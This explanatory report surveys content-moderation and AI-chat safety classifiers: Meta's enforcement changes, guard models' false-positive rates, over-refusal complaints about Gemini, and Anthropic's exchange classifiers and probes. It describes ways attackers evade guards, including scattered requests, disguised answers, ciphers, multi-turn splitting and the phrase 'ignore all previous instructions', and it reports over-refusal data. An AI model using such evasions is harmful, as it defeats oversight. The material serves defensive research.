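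Context improved Yu and colleagues' classifier only a little, raising its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.58 to 0.61 out of 1. The statistically significant improvements came from versions that also had extra training data, so context alone may not explain them. Among the errors that context fixed, 48% involved replies that contained too little information, and 19% involved sarcasm or irony. Negation and rhetorical questions still caused more than half of the errors that the researchers sampled from their best version.

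Other studies suggest that the choice of context matters. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and finds that adding generic context often did nothing or made classifiers worse. More carefully chosen context, such as usernames and article titles in Gao and Huang's work, raised F1 scores by two to six percentage points. In one of these projects, *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), raters saw the news article and the tweet that announced it. News titles and earlier comments raised the classifier's score by two points when it only had to label comments as hateful or not, and by six when it had to sort them into finer categories.

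Language models can use context without special training. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested several models on 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. Adding a two-sentence description of the video raised recall by 12 percentage points on average. People wrote the descriptions by hand, which a platform couldn't do for every video.

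More capable models haven't removed the difficulty. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages read nearly 3,000 Reddit comments in their threads and explain what each one implied. Models did better than chance but left a lot of room for improvement. Many of the raters' apparent disagreements came from defensible readings of the same comment, so no classifier could have agreed with every rater. The researchers used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to label their training data, so their results may understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

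All these experiments have an advantage over chat, because the context in a comment thread usually comes from somebody other than the commenter. Yu and colleagues also removed every pair in which one person had written both comments. In chat, the user writes all the earlier messages except the model's answers. An attacker can invent a harmless setting before asking a dangerous question, so the conversation is less reliable context for a chat classifier than a thread is for a moderator.

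### Meta raises the bar for removal

By 2021, more than 97% of the hate speech Facebook removed had been found by its automated systems before any user reported it, according to Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). The figure was 23.6% when the company began publishing it.

On January 7, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would remove less content. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, he said Facebook should return to its "roots around free expression" and argued that governments and established media had pushed for increasing censorship. Meta also wanted to reduce mistaken removals. It estimated that it had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, excluding its action against large spam attacks, and that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Even at two million removals a day,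 that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes a day.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required more than one review before a removal. For less serious violations, it relied more on users to report a post first. Waiting for a report brings in some of the missing context, because the person who complains has often seen the whole exchange. But somebody then has to see the abuse before Meta acts, and in an AI chat no other person is present to report the user.

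Meta reports on both kinds of error. It tracks harmful posts left up by estimating prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. Since late 2025 it has also published precision, a measure of wrong removals, based on samples of removed posts that reviewers recheck. The table shows violent and graphic content on Facebook, where the change was largest.

| Period | Wrong removals | Violent content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change in violent content |
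|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | US mistakes cut by half | about 0.09% | More people shared it; work to reduce mistakes |
| Mid-2025 | US mistakes down more than 75% | Higher, no figure given | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter 2025 | Under 10% on Facebook | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and procedures |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | Similar, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology (for the fall) |
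| Mid-2026 | About 9% on Facebook | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Violent content thus makes up about three times as large a share of views as it did before the change. It is unclear how much of that increase comes from the higher thresholds. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise to the effort to reduce mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the next rise mainly to how reviewers labeled the samples, which would mean the earlier figures had been too low. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company would start using AI to help measure prevalence, so the latest figures may not be comparable with the older ones either.

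The improvement in wrong removals is also hard to interpret. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures are only slightly better than the top of the range Meta gave for December 2024, and the two estimates may cover different kinds of removals. Meta also said it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. But people posted hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million.

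### What the critics said

Social Media Today, a trade publication, objected that a company that removes less will necessarily make fewer mistakes, but will also leave more harmful content up. For example, suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts with a precision of 85%, so 150 removals are wrong. If it cuts removals to 400 and precision rises to 91%, 36 are wrong, a drop of 76%. But the number of harmful posts it removes also falls, from 850 to 364. Meta's 75% reduction in US mistakes could reflect better judgment, fewer removals or both.

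Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook took down 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. But Meta had also loosened its rules on hateful content, so some posts it would previously have removed no longer counted as violations.

Bullying on Facebook rose only slightly at first, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, an increase Meta attributed to a spike in March. The new rate was no higher than the 0.08% Meta reported in 2022. But Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that this measure includes only bullying that reviewers can recognize without a deeper understanding of the context. If the change allowed more abuse that only the victim and a few classmates would understand, the published figure wouldn't include it.

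The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, said in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced the new policies "hastily" and hadn't told the public whether it had first examined their effect on human rights. The Board also recommended that Meta study the possible harm to immigrants, especially refugees and asylum seekers. Meta initially responded, in *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle*, that it was assessing whether this was feasible. EFF was more sympathetic. It welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation had made "all sorts of mistakes", but wanted Meta to reduce those mistakes for everyone, including people who weren't discussing the most heated US political topics.

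Meta wrote in early 2025 that narrow enforcement misses harmful posts, while broad enforcement ends up "subjecting too many people to frustrating enforcement actions". Changing a classifier's threshold reduces one error at the expense of the other, but a better classifier can reduce both. Meta said in 2026 that large language models had closed gaps in its enforcement against nudity on Facebook, where prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in six months. Its overall precision stayed at about nine in ten, but that figure doesn't show whether the new models took down more harmless pictures.

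## Chat classifiers that judge one message at a time

The first safety classifiers for AI chat worked much like the tools that social platforms already used. They scored one piece of text at a time for several kinds of harm, and the service blocked the text if a score was too high. Many current classifiers still work this way. On a well-known test of harmless prompts with alarming words, recent ones wrongly flag roughly 3% to 10%. But one of them flagged 4% on that test and 40% of the harmless prompts in another, so the rate on a single test is a poor guide to how often such a classifier will wrongly flag people's messages.

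### From a moderation score to a block

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, OpenAI's classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Such content is rare in ordinary traffic, so the team used active learning, in which software picks the examples that would be most useful for people to label next. Developers could send text to OpenAI's moderation service and get back a score for each category. A later version also classifies images, according to *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024).

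Meta's Llama Guard followed in 2023. It is a guard model, a language model trained to classify text instead of answering it. It receives a list of forbidden categories along with a prompt or an answer, and writes out a verdict. *HaloGuard 1.0* credits Llama Guard with establishing this approach and reports that open guard models usually have roughly 9 to 14 categories.

Guard models also look for a wider range of harm. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) lists results on WildGuardMix, a test set that includes requests for help with fraud and cyberattacks. OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 score of 12 out of 100, compared with 77 for Llama Guard 3. A likely reason is that a polite request for help with fraud contains nothing hateful, sexual or violent.

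Google's *Safety and content filters* explains how the filter for its Gemini models uses scores to block answers. The filter gives each answer a probability for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. It sorts each probability into one of four levels, from negligible to high, and the developer chooses the level at which blocking starts. In one sample, an answer scores 0.95 for dangerous content, which counts as high, and the filter blocks it.

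Another of Google's samples is a request for Gemini to be as mean as possible and list disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. At the strictest setting, the filter gives the answer a harassment probability of 0.72 and blocks it. Google defines harassment as abuse of another individual, and the universe is not an individual. The filter would have allowed the joke if the developer had set it to block only high scores.

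A high probability of harm also doesn't mean that the harm is serious. Google's *Safety settings* points out that "The robot punched me" might score higher than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes a worse injury. A service can account for severity by setting a different threshold for each kind of harm, which *PGuard* (2026), a guard from Alibaba, allows. By the break-even rule for spam, if missing one weapons request is as bad as 999 wrong blocks, λ is 1/999 and the service should block at a probability of 0.1%. For insults, the two errors might be about equally bad, so the threshold would be about 50%.

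By late 2026, the original Llama Guard was obsolete, but new guards, including *PGuard* in November, were still often compared with Llama Guard 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and one version checks an answer piece by piece as the chat model writes it.

### How not to bomb a test

A classifier that reacts to the word "bomb" will flag a student who asks, "How can I not bomb the test at school?" XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, measures this kind of mistake. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, plus 200 harmful prompts so that a classifier can't do well by flagging nothing.

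Islam and colleagues compared several guards on XSTest. They gave false-positive rates only for ARBITER and LR-GUARD, the two they developed, but the other guards' rates can be calculated from their precision and recall. Llama Guard 4, for example, had a recall of 77.5%, so it caught 155 of the 200 harmful prompts. Its precision was 90.1%, so it flagged about 172 prompts in total. That means it wrongly flagged about 17 of the 250 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 6.8%.

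| Guard | Harmful prompts caught, of 200 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 250 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 160 | 8 | 3.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 155 | 17 | 6.8% |
| GradSafe | 187 | 24 | 9.6% |
| RLShield (Llama 3.1 version) | 182 | 9 | 3.6% |
| ARBITER | 194 | 12 | 4.8% |
| LR-GUARD | 191 | 10 | 4.0% |

Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor on both kinds of prompt, though the differences are small and may be partly due to chance. Both models had low false-positive rates, but the tradeoff was that each missed at least a fifth of the harmful prompts.

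### One guard, many error rates

The version of LR-GUARD that Islam and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix flagged 4.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, 5.3% of those in ToxicChat (a collection of real conversations with chatbots), and 40.1% of those in the AEGIS2.0 test set. A version trained on AEGIS2.0's own examples flagged 16.5% of the harmless prompts there. Part of the gap probably comes from disagreement about what counts as unsafe, since a guard learns the rules of whoever labeled its training data. This explanation helps the developer, who can change the rules, but not the user whose prompt was blocked.

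Results for other guards vary just as much:

- Llama Guard rejected 22 of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts meant to provoke over-refusal, in *HE-Guardrail* (2026). It also rejected 11 of 805 everyday requests.
- With a different setup, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that 35% of 400 OR-Bench prompts got no answer. This figure includes refusals by the chat model itself. On another 100 harmless prompts, 26 got no answer with the guard, compared with 8 without it.
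- ShieldGemma, the Google guard model that flagged no harmless prompts seeded with attack words, did much worse in *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guards. There the ShieldGemma models blocked safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content.

XSTest's prompts are also short and artificial. Real requests may include pages of code, a server log or half a novel, which give a classifier more chances to flag something. Because XSTest has been public since 2024, developers can also train on its prompts or on close imitations. A low error rate may then mean only that the classifier has learned to handle this kind of prompt.

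A bigger limitation is that almost any reader can tell that XSTest's harmless prompts are harmless. The student, for example, clearly doesn't want to blow up a school. But either a defender or an attacker could ask the same question about malware, and understanding the question perfectly won't reveal which one is asking. XSTest therefore measures whether a classifier understands language, which is necessary but far from sufficient for judging dual-use requests.

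### How a network learns a word shortcut

Suppose a guard's training data contains 1,000 prompts with the word "bomb", of which 950 are harmful. Training adjusts the network in small steps that each reduce its errors on the examples. The quickest improvement is to raise the danger score whenever "bomb" appears, because that gives the right verdict 95% of the time. That leaves only 50 misjudged prompts from which the network can learn to distinguish explosives from harmless uses of the word, such as "bomb an exam".

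*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes the same process in defenses against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI model reads. Phrases like "ignore instructions" are common in the attack examples and rare in the harmless ones. Attacks also tend to come at the end of the text, so the classifier learns position as another shortcut. It then flags harmless text that contains the phrases and misses attacks that avoid them.

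This is a more general form of the problem that toxicity classifiers had with the word "gay". *GLiGuard* reports that its guard flagged prompts starting with "ignore all previous instructions" even when the rest was harmless. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 flagged no harmless prompts with one attack word, but they flagged 3.54% and 2.65% of those with three. These percentages represent only four and three prompts, but the increase is what we would expect if the classifiers were reacting to the words themselves.

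Adding 900 harmless prompts about bombing exams, bath bombs and wartime history would mean that "bomb" appears in 950 harmful and 950 harmless prompts. The shortcut would then be right only half the time, so the network would have to use the rest of the sentence. Adding 900 harmless recipes instead would leave the shortcut as accurate as before, because none contains the word.

Astroware's matched examples cover every harmful subcategory in its training data. Its two guards had average false-positive rates of 4.3% and 3.5% over seven tests, and the smaller guard missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. These are good results, but they come from the whole design, so they don't show how much the matched examples contributed.

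In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) ran a more controlled experiment, though on chat models instead of separate classifiers. They suspected that stock phrases such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" were teaching models to react to surface words. The same sentence follows every kind of harmful prompt in the training data, so it doesn't show what was wrong with any of them. They trained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals, and changed only how the refusals were written.

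| Refusals in the training data | Harmless XSTest prompts answered, Llama 3.1 | Harmless XSTest prompts answered, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then a reason | 39% | 49% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 56% |
| Reason only | 71% | 75% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 83% |

The models also answered slightly more of one set of harmful requests. With the most specific reasons, the share answered rose from 2% to 5% for Llama and from 0% to 8% for Mistral. Still, the models answered far more harmless prompts without any new harmless examples. A guard trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels gets about as little information as a model trained on stock phrases. Training guards on reasons might therefore help them too, although Kim and Kim didn't test this.

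### Checking the answer

A guard can avoid many of these mistakes by looking at the chat model's answer. Advice on how to pass an exam contains nothing about explosives, whatever word the student used. In *SelfGrader* (2026), Llama Guard's false-positive rate was 5.40% when it checked prompts and 1.00% when it checked after the model had answered.

Li and Zhan (2026) go further in *Safe Responses Matter*, arguing that even a harmful prompt doesn't need to be blocked if the chat model is going to refuse it or reply with a warning. Their guard, OutGuard, is for models that accept both images and text. It uses the model's hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it works on an answer, to predict before the user sees the answer whether it will be harmful.

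Much of the benefit came from changing what the guard learned to predict. Li and Zhan retrained an older guard, LoD, with labels that described the chat model's answers. With the chat model LLaVA, the share of harmless answers that LoD blocked fell from 63% to 11%, while the share of harmful answers it missed rose from 0.3% to 9.5%. But they counted the chat model's refusals as harmless answers, and a user loses very little when a guard blocks a refusal.

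XSTest gives a better idea of the effect on honest users. Li and Zhan made a matching image for each of its harmless prompts. With LLaVA, OutGuard refused 58.4% of them, while the other guards refused 71% to 100%. With Qwen 3.5, OutGuard refused 63.2% and the others refused 78% to 100%. Few people would want to use a service that refused more than half of such questions. OutGuard's harmless training examples were ordinary questions about pictures, so it had probably seen few harmless prompts with alarming words. A guard that predicts the answer still needs matched examples.

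### The complaints about Gemini

In March 2026, users of Google AI Studio, a website where people can try Gemini models, began complaining that its filters had become much stricter. *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, contains many reports from people writing fiction. They said that blocks used to stop an answer partway and leave the text visible, but now made the whole answer disappear. One gave a baby eating ice cream as an example of what set off the filter. In *Content blocked bug*, another user complained that blocked answers still counted toward usage, so paying customers were charged for text they never saw.

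Some complaints describe the mistake you would expect from a filter that checks one message at a time. In *False Positive Trigger / Context-Blindness in Safety Layer*, a user had asked Gemini to play a rude character from a science fiction series. The user says the filter then flagged the character's insults, such as "hairless ape", as harassment or hate speech. Only the earlier conversation showed that the user had asked for those insults.

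These reports are not measurements, because people whose requests go through have no reason to post, and users can only guess why a request failed. In *Safety classifier false-positives breaking basic HVAC engineering tasks*, a Finnish user blamed a safety classifier when Gemini wouldn't calculate the best diameter for an air duct. But Gemini replied in Finnish that it was only a language model and didn't understand the message, so the cause could just as well have been a language problem.

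*Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, reports that the Gemini app's store rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 after an update in late August. Ratings can fall for many reasons, and some evidence suggests that filters weren't most users' main concern, at least before that update. In July, the Google executive Josh Woodward asked people on X what Gemini should have fixed long ago, and got more than 1,700 replies. Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026) reports that the only guardrail mentioned in the top ten requests he chose was the one on celebrity likenesses, which Google decided to keep.

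Google has partly explained what users saw. According to its documentation, the adjustable filters are off by default for recent models, but protections against "core harms", such as danger to children, are always on. A user can therefore turn every setting off and still get a block. The error codes include one called "blocklist", so some kind of list still seems to be in use in 2026.

A reply in *Why expose safety controls in AI Studio if they don’t actually work?* describes the visible settings as "a very old set of safety filters" kept as a backup for early Gemini models. Users in the longer thread attribute this reply to Logan Kilpatrick of Google. When he later wrote there that a problem with displayed errors should be fixed, they complained that he still hadn't addressed the filtering. Neither reply included a false-positive rate, which is needed to tell a widespread problem from a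 vocal minority.

### Why judge single messages at all

Despite these mistakes, message-level filters are worth keeping because they take little processing time, which matters when a service has to check every request. *PGuard* reuses calculations that the chat model makes anyway and adds only 0.82% to 2.26% to the total processing time on a large model. LR-GUARD needs about 0.07 seconds for a bare verdict, while ARBITER, which writes out its reasoning first, needs more than nine seconds. Speed is especially important for answers that appear as the model writes them, since a service can't take back what the user has already read.

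The method that uses less compute may be just as accurate. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a small classifier that gives its verdict in one step performed about as well as a far larger guard that reasons first. As the paper acknowledges, this could also mean that the usual tests are too easy for reasoning to help, which is plausible given XSTest's simple puzzles.

A message-level filter is also better for privacy, because it needs no stored conversations or account records. *HE-Guardrail* checks prompts while they stay encrypted, so the server never reads them, and leaves encrypted conversation histories to future work.

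A classifier that judges one message at a time is also easier to audit. An inspector can resubmit a message, change one word, or compare two versions of the filter without reconstructing the user's earlier activity. LR-GUARD also lists the phrases that made it flag a prompt and can produce a written explanation on request. But when a person checked 100 of these explanations, only 85 matched the guard's verdict, so rerunning the message is the more reliable test.

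Some text is harmful regardless of who asks for it or what came earlier in the conversation. Sexual material involving children is the clearest case, and complete instructions for making a nerve agent are nearly as clear. Google's filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information can't be switched off. For this kind of content, more context would do little except let users invent excuses.

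Attackers can still disguise the message itself. *TRACE* found that guards had trouble with harmful prompts written in simple codes, such as a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, much as early spam filters did with "V1agra". Attackers can also spread a request over several messages, none of which looks dangerous alone. A classifier that judges one message at a time will miss such a request, however well it reads each message.

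## Chat classifiers that read the whole exchange and earlier turns

Some newer classifiers read the answer together with the request, and others read the whole conversation or even the user's recent chats. In Anthropic's tests, reading the request and answer together seems to have made the system harder to break, but the tests don't show that it led to fewer wrong blocks. Classifiers that add up risk over a long conversation are less mature. In one study, a tiny change in the threshold switched the classifier from flagging every ordinary conversation to flagging none.

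### Training from written rules

In January 2025, Anthropic published a way to train classifiers from written rules instead of hand-labeled messages. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the set of rules a constitution, which lists both forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.

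The training data comes from the rules in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software makes many versions of each example by translating it, rewording it or wrapping it in a known jailbreak.
3. A language model invents further attacks, including some that run over several turns.
4. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary harmless requests, which they collected from contractors and not from Claude's users.

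The company can exempt a kind of harmless question by adding a line to the permitted list and generating new examples. Sharma and colleagues considered this list essential for limiting over-refusal. The list serves much the same purpose as Astroware's matched examples.

The first system used one classifier to read the user's input and another to read only the answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated the chance that the full answer would be harmful, and the service stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. Because the output classifier did not read the request, the input classifier also had to block requests for encoded answers.

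### Three refusal rates

People often quote a refusal rate of 0.38% for this system, but Sharma and colleagues tested three versions with very different rates.

| Version | Subjects covered | Effect on real Claude traffic | How the researchers tested its defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% refused | Paid testers, for an estimated 4,720 hours |
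| Improved | The same | About 1.74% refused | A sample of the testers' earlier attacks |
| Improved | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | Automated attacks |

About 183 active testers tried to get the prototype to answer ten questions about weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of them found one method that got all ten answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The result is impressive, but the prototype was unusable because it refused almost half of all requests. The testers didn't try to break the two improved versions.

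The 0.38% comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. With so few, the true figure could easily lie between 0.2% and 0.6%. Running the chat model with the classifiers also took 23.7% more computing power than running it alone. The protected model refused over 95% of the automated attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers. Refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, so the average understates the effect on chemists.

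### Reading the answer beside the request

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the design with separate classifiers. Attackers got a request past the input classifier by scattering its pieces through a longer, harmless text. They also had the chat model disguise its answer, so the output classifier didn't flag it.

These tricks made the chat model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of this kind on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker would therefore get many wrong answers, but the gap between the two results suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

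Anthropic's solution was the exchange classifier, which reads the model's answer together with the request that produced it. It first checks the request alone. Then, as the chat model writes, it checks each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation. This exposes disguised answers and helps with requests scattered in pieces, which are often easier to recognize once the chat model starts combining them. The researchers didn't have to train a new classifier, because their input classifier already worked well when it was given the answers too. But it was larger than the old output classifier, so the new system needed 50% more computing power for its checks than the old one.

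To compare the designs, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Testers then tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got more than five of the eight answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The old design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 test queries, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000, less than half the rate.

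With only 15 failures, luck could explain the difference. If the two designs were equally hard to break, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 failures about one time in four. Other evidence also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Testers found four attacks on the old design that got all eight questions answered, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. They found only one such attack on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

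### A cheap check before an expensive one

The next step was to reduce compute with a cascade, in which a lighter classifier screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first classifier in Cunningham and colleagues' cascade used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, running it on a million exchanges would take 1,000,000 units. The cascade would take about 433,000 units, with about 333,000 for the first stage and 100,000 for the second.

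A cascade also makes the first classifier's false positives much less harmful. If it wrongly flags a student's question, the service uses a little more computing power and the student still gets an answer, provided the second classifier classifies the question as harmless. A lexical classifier is well suited to this first stage. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's cascade starts with a fast classifier that decides only whether a message is about biology. A service that blocked every message this classifier flagged would be useless to biologists, but they aren't harmed when it only selects messages for the second classifier to check.

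The drawback is that the second classifier never receives what the first one misses, so the researchers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

In the paid testing program, the two-stage version had five serious failures in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the single exchange classifier. No attack got all eight questions answered in detail similar to an unprotected model's. But expert testers outside the program, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found jailbreaks that worked across most questions. The failure rates in these tests therefore reflect only what the paid testers found, and a more skilled attacker may do better.

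### Probes that read the chat model's activations

The final version replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, which is much cheaper. Like OutGuard, it reads the numbers inside the chat model, called activations, which depend on everything in the conversation so far. At each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = (w₁ × a₁) + (w₂ × a₂) + … + b

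Here the a's are the activations, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant. The probability of harm is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a score z of 0 means 50%, and higher scores mean a higher probability. Since the chat model already calculates the activations, the probe adds very little computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

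A single odd word can produce a high score, which would stop a harmless answer halfway. The researchers reduced this risk by averaging each token's score with those just before it:

smoothed score at token t = (z at t + z at t − 1 + … + z at t − M + 1) ÷ M

They found that an M of about 16 worked best. Suppose 15 tokens in a chemistry lesson score −4 and the next one scores 8. By itself, the last token's score would mean a 99.97% probability of harm. The smoothed score is (8 − 60) ÷ 16 = −3.25, or about 4%, so the lesson continues. If all 16 tokens scored 2, the smoothed score would be 2, or 88%. In use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

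Training had to solve another problem. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often starts harmlessly. If the same opening led to a harmful answer in one example and a harmless answer in another, ordinary training would push the probe toward a probability of 50% for the opening. The researchers instead gave each position in the text a weight that depends on its smoothed score:

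weight of a position = e^(its smoothed score) ÷ sum of e^(smoothed score) over all positions

If one position scores −4 and another scores 2, the second gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, even when the exchange turns harmful later. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes the probe's highest score, which is the one that would have caused a wrong block.

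The probe nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 at stopping recorded attacks, but it flagged harmless science requests more often. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the classifier. For those exchanges, the combined score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives a virologist's question a 3 and the classifier gives it a −4, the combined score is −0.15, so the classifier's score offsets the probe's.

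Anthropic ran this system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of requests. Out of a million requests, the probe would send about 55,000 to the classifier, and about 500 would end in a refusal.

### What the context bought

The table puts Cunningham and colleagues' four systems side by side. The first row is their own rebuilt version of the older design.

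| System | Computing power for checks (old design = 100) | Serious failures in testing | Failures per million test queries | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

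Published refusal rates fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but more than nine tenths of that drop came before the exchange classifier, which reads requests and answers together. The rebuilt older design still read them separately and refused only 0.073% of live requests. Part of the drop may not be an improvement, because the 0.38% and 0.073% figures come from different rules, thresholds and samples of traffic.

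The next drop, from 0.073% to 0.038%, does coincide with the switch to an exchange classifier. But the comparison isn't a fair test, because each figure comes from its system's first week in use, and the traffic may have differed. On the one set of conversations that both designs judged, the researchers had set the refusal rates to be equal, so the controlled part of the experiment could show a gain only in robustness to attack.

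The cascade version used 5.4 times less computing power than the exchange classifier, and a factor of three came from the newer second-stage classifier alone. Probes then reduced the computing power by another factor of eight. The cascade and the newer models did not noticeably improve robustness. The final system may have, but one failure is too few to tell.

If a system became more robust, a provider could raise its threshold until it caught only as many attacks as before, which would reduce wrong blocks. The size of the reduction is unknown, but Llama Guard made far fewer false positives in *SelfGrader* when it checked after the answer, which suggests that it could be large. In the toxicity experiments, the previous comment mattered a lot for a few comments and hardly at all for most, which suggests looking for the benefit in the few chats where context matters. A useful test would run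 the same classifier with and without the context on harmless questions from chemists and biologists.

### Adding up risk over many turns

An exchange classifier can see earlier turns, but its training doesn't necessarily teach it to notice a slow change. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tried to measure such changes directly. They looked for conversations in which every turn seems safe by itself but the whole adds up to something harmful. Their system updates three signals after each turn:

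- Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject. The system turns the opening and a summary of the current state into lists of numbers and compares them. A score of 0 means no change.
- Accumulation measures how much the chat model has revealed about each person or organization, with more weight on sensitive details. The system squares the share of details revealed, so that the risk rises faster as a profile nears completion. Two of six details about a person count as 0.11, while five of six count as 0.69.
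- Compliance measures whether the chat model's refusals are becoming less frequent over about six turns, which may mean that the user is wearing it down.

After adjusting the signals to run from 0 to 1, the simplest version combines them:

risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × accumulation + 0.20 × compliance

With drift at 0.3, accumulation at 0.4 and compliance at 0.7, the risk is 0.425, just below the suggested warning level of 0.45. If the model reveals a little more and accumulation reaches 0.5, the risk rises to 0.47 and triggers a warning.

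The formula is easy to understand, but it barely worked. In a test on artificial eight-turn conversations, half of them harmful and half harmless on matching topics, it scored 0.598 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A threshold that caught about 90% of the harmful conversations also flagged two thirds of the harmless ones. For example, harmless chats about Marie Curie and Alan Turing looked like attempts to collect personal information because they contained so many names and places.

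Drift also caused problems, because people often change the subject. When the researchers compared three-turn attacks with ordinary three-turn chats, the formula scored 0.083, far worse than guessing, because the ordinary chats drifted more than the attacks did.

A small neural network that learned how to combine the signals did much better, scoring 0.993 on the artificial conversations. Part of that score came from memorization, because it fell to 0.829 when a language model reworded the sentences used to build the conversations. Another version, trained to ignore the type of attack, scored 0.919 on both the original and reworded conversations.

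### From no false alarms to nothing but false alarms

Mishra and colleagues also ran their systems on about 1,000 ordinary conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users posted online. The paper's text gives false-alarm rates from 0% to 20%, depending on the version. In a smaller test, the formula had flagged all 120 ordinary conversations when it used an earlier threshold set on a different dataset. Two of the results differ between the paper's text and its table.

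| Version | Threshold | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, early threshold | 0.018 | 100% |
| Formula, later thresholds | 0.994 and 0.643 | 0% |
| Network, original sentences | 0.994 | 11.6% in the text, 0% in the table |
| Network, reworded sentences | 0.643 | 20% |
| Network that ignores attack type, original sentences | 0.667 | 0% in the text, 60% in the table |
| Network that ignores attack type, reworded sentences | 0.697 | 0% |

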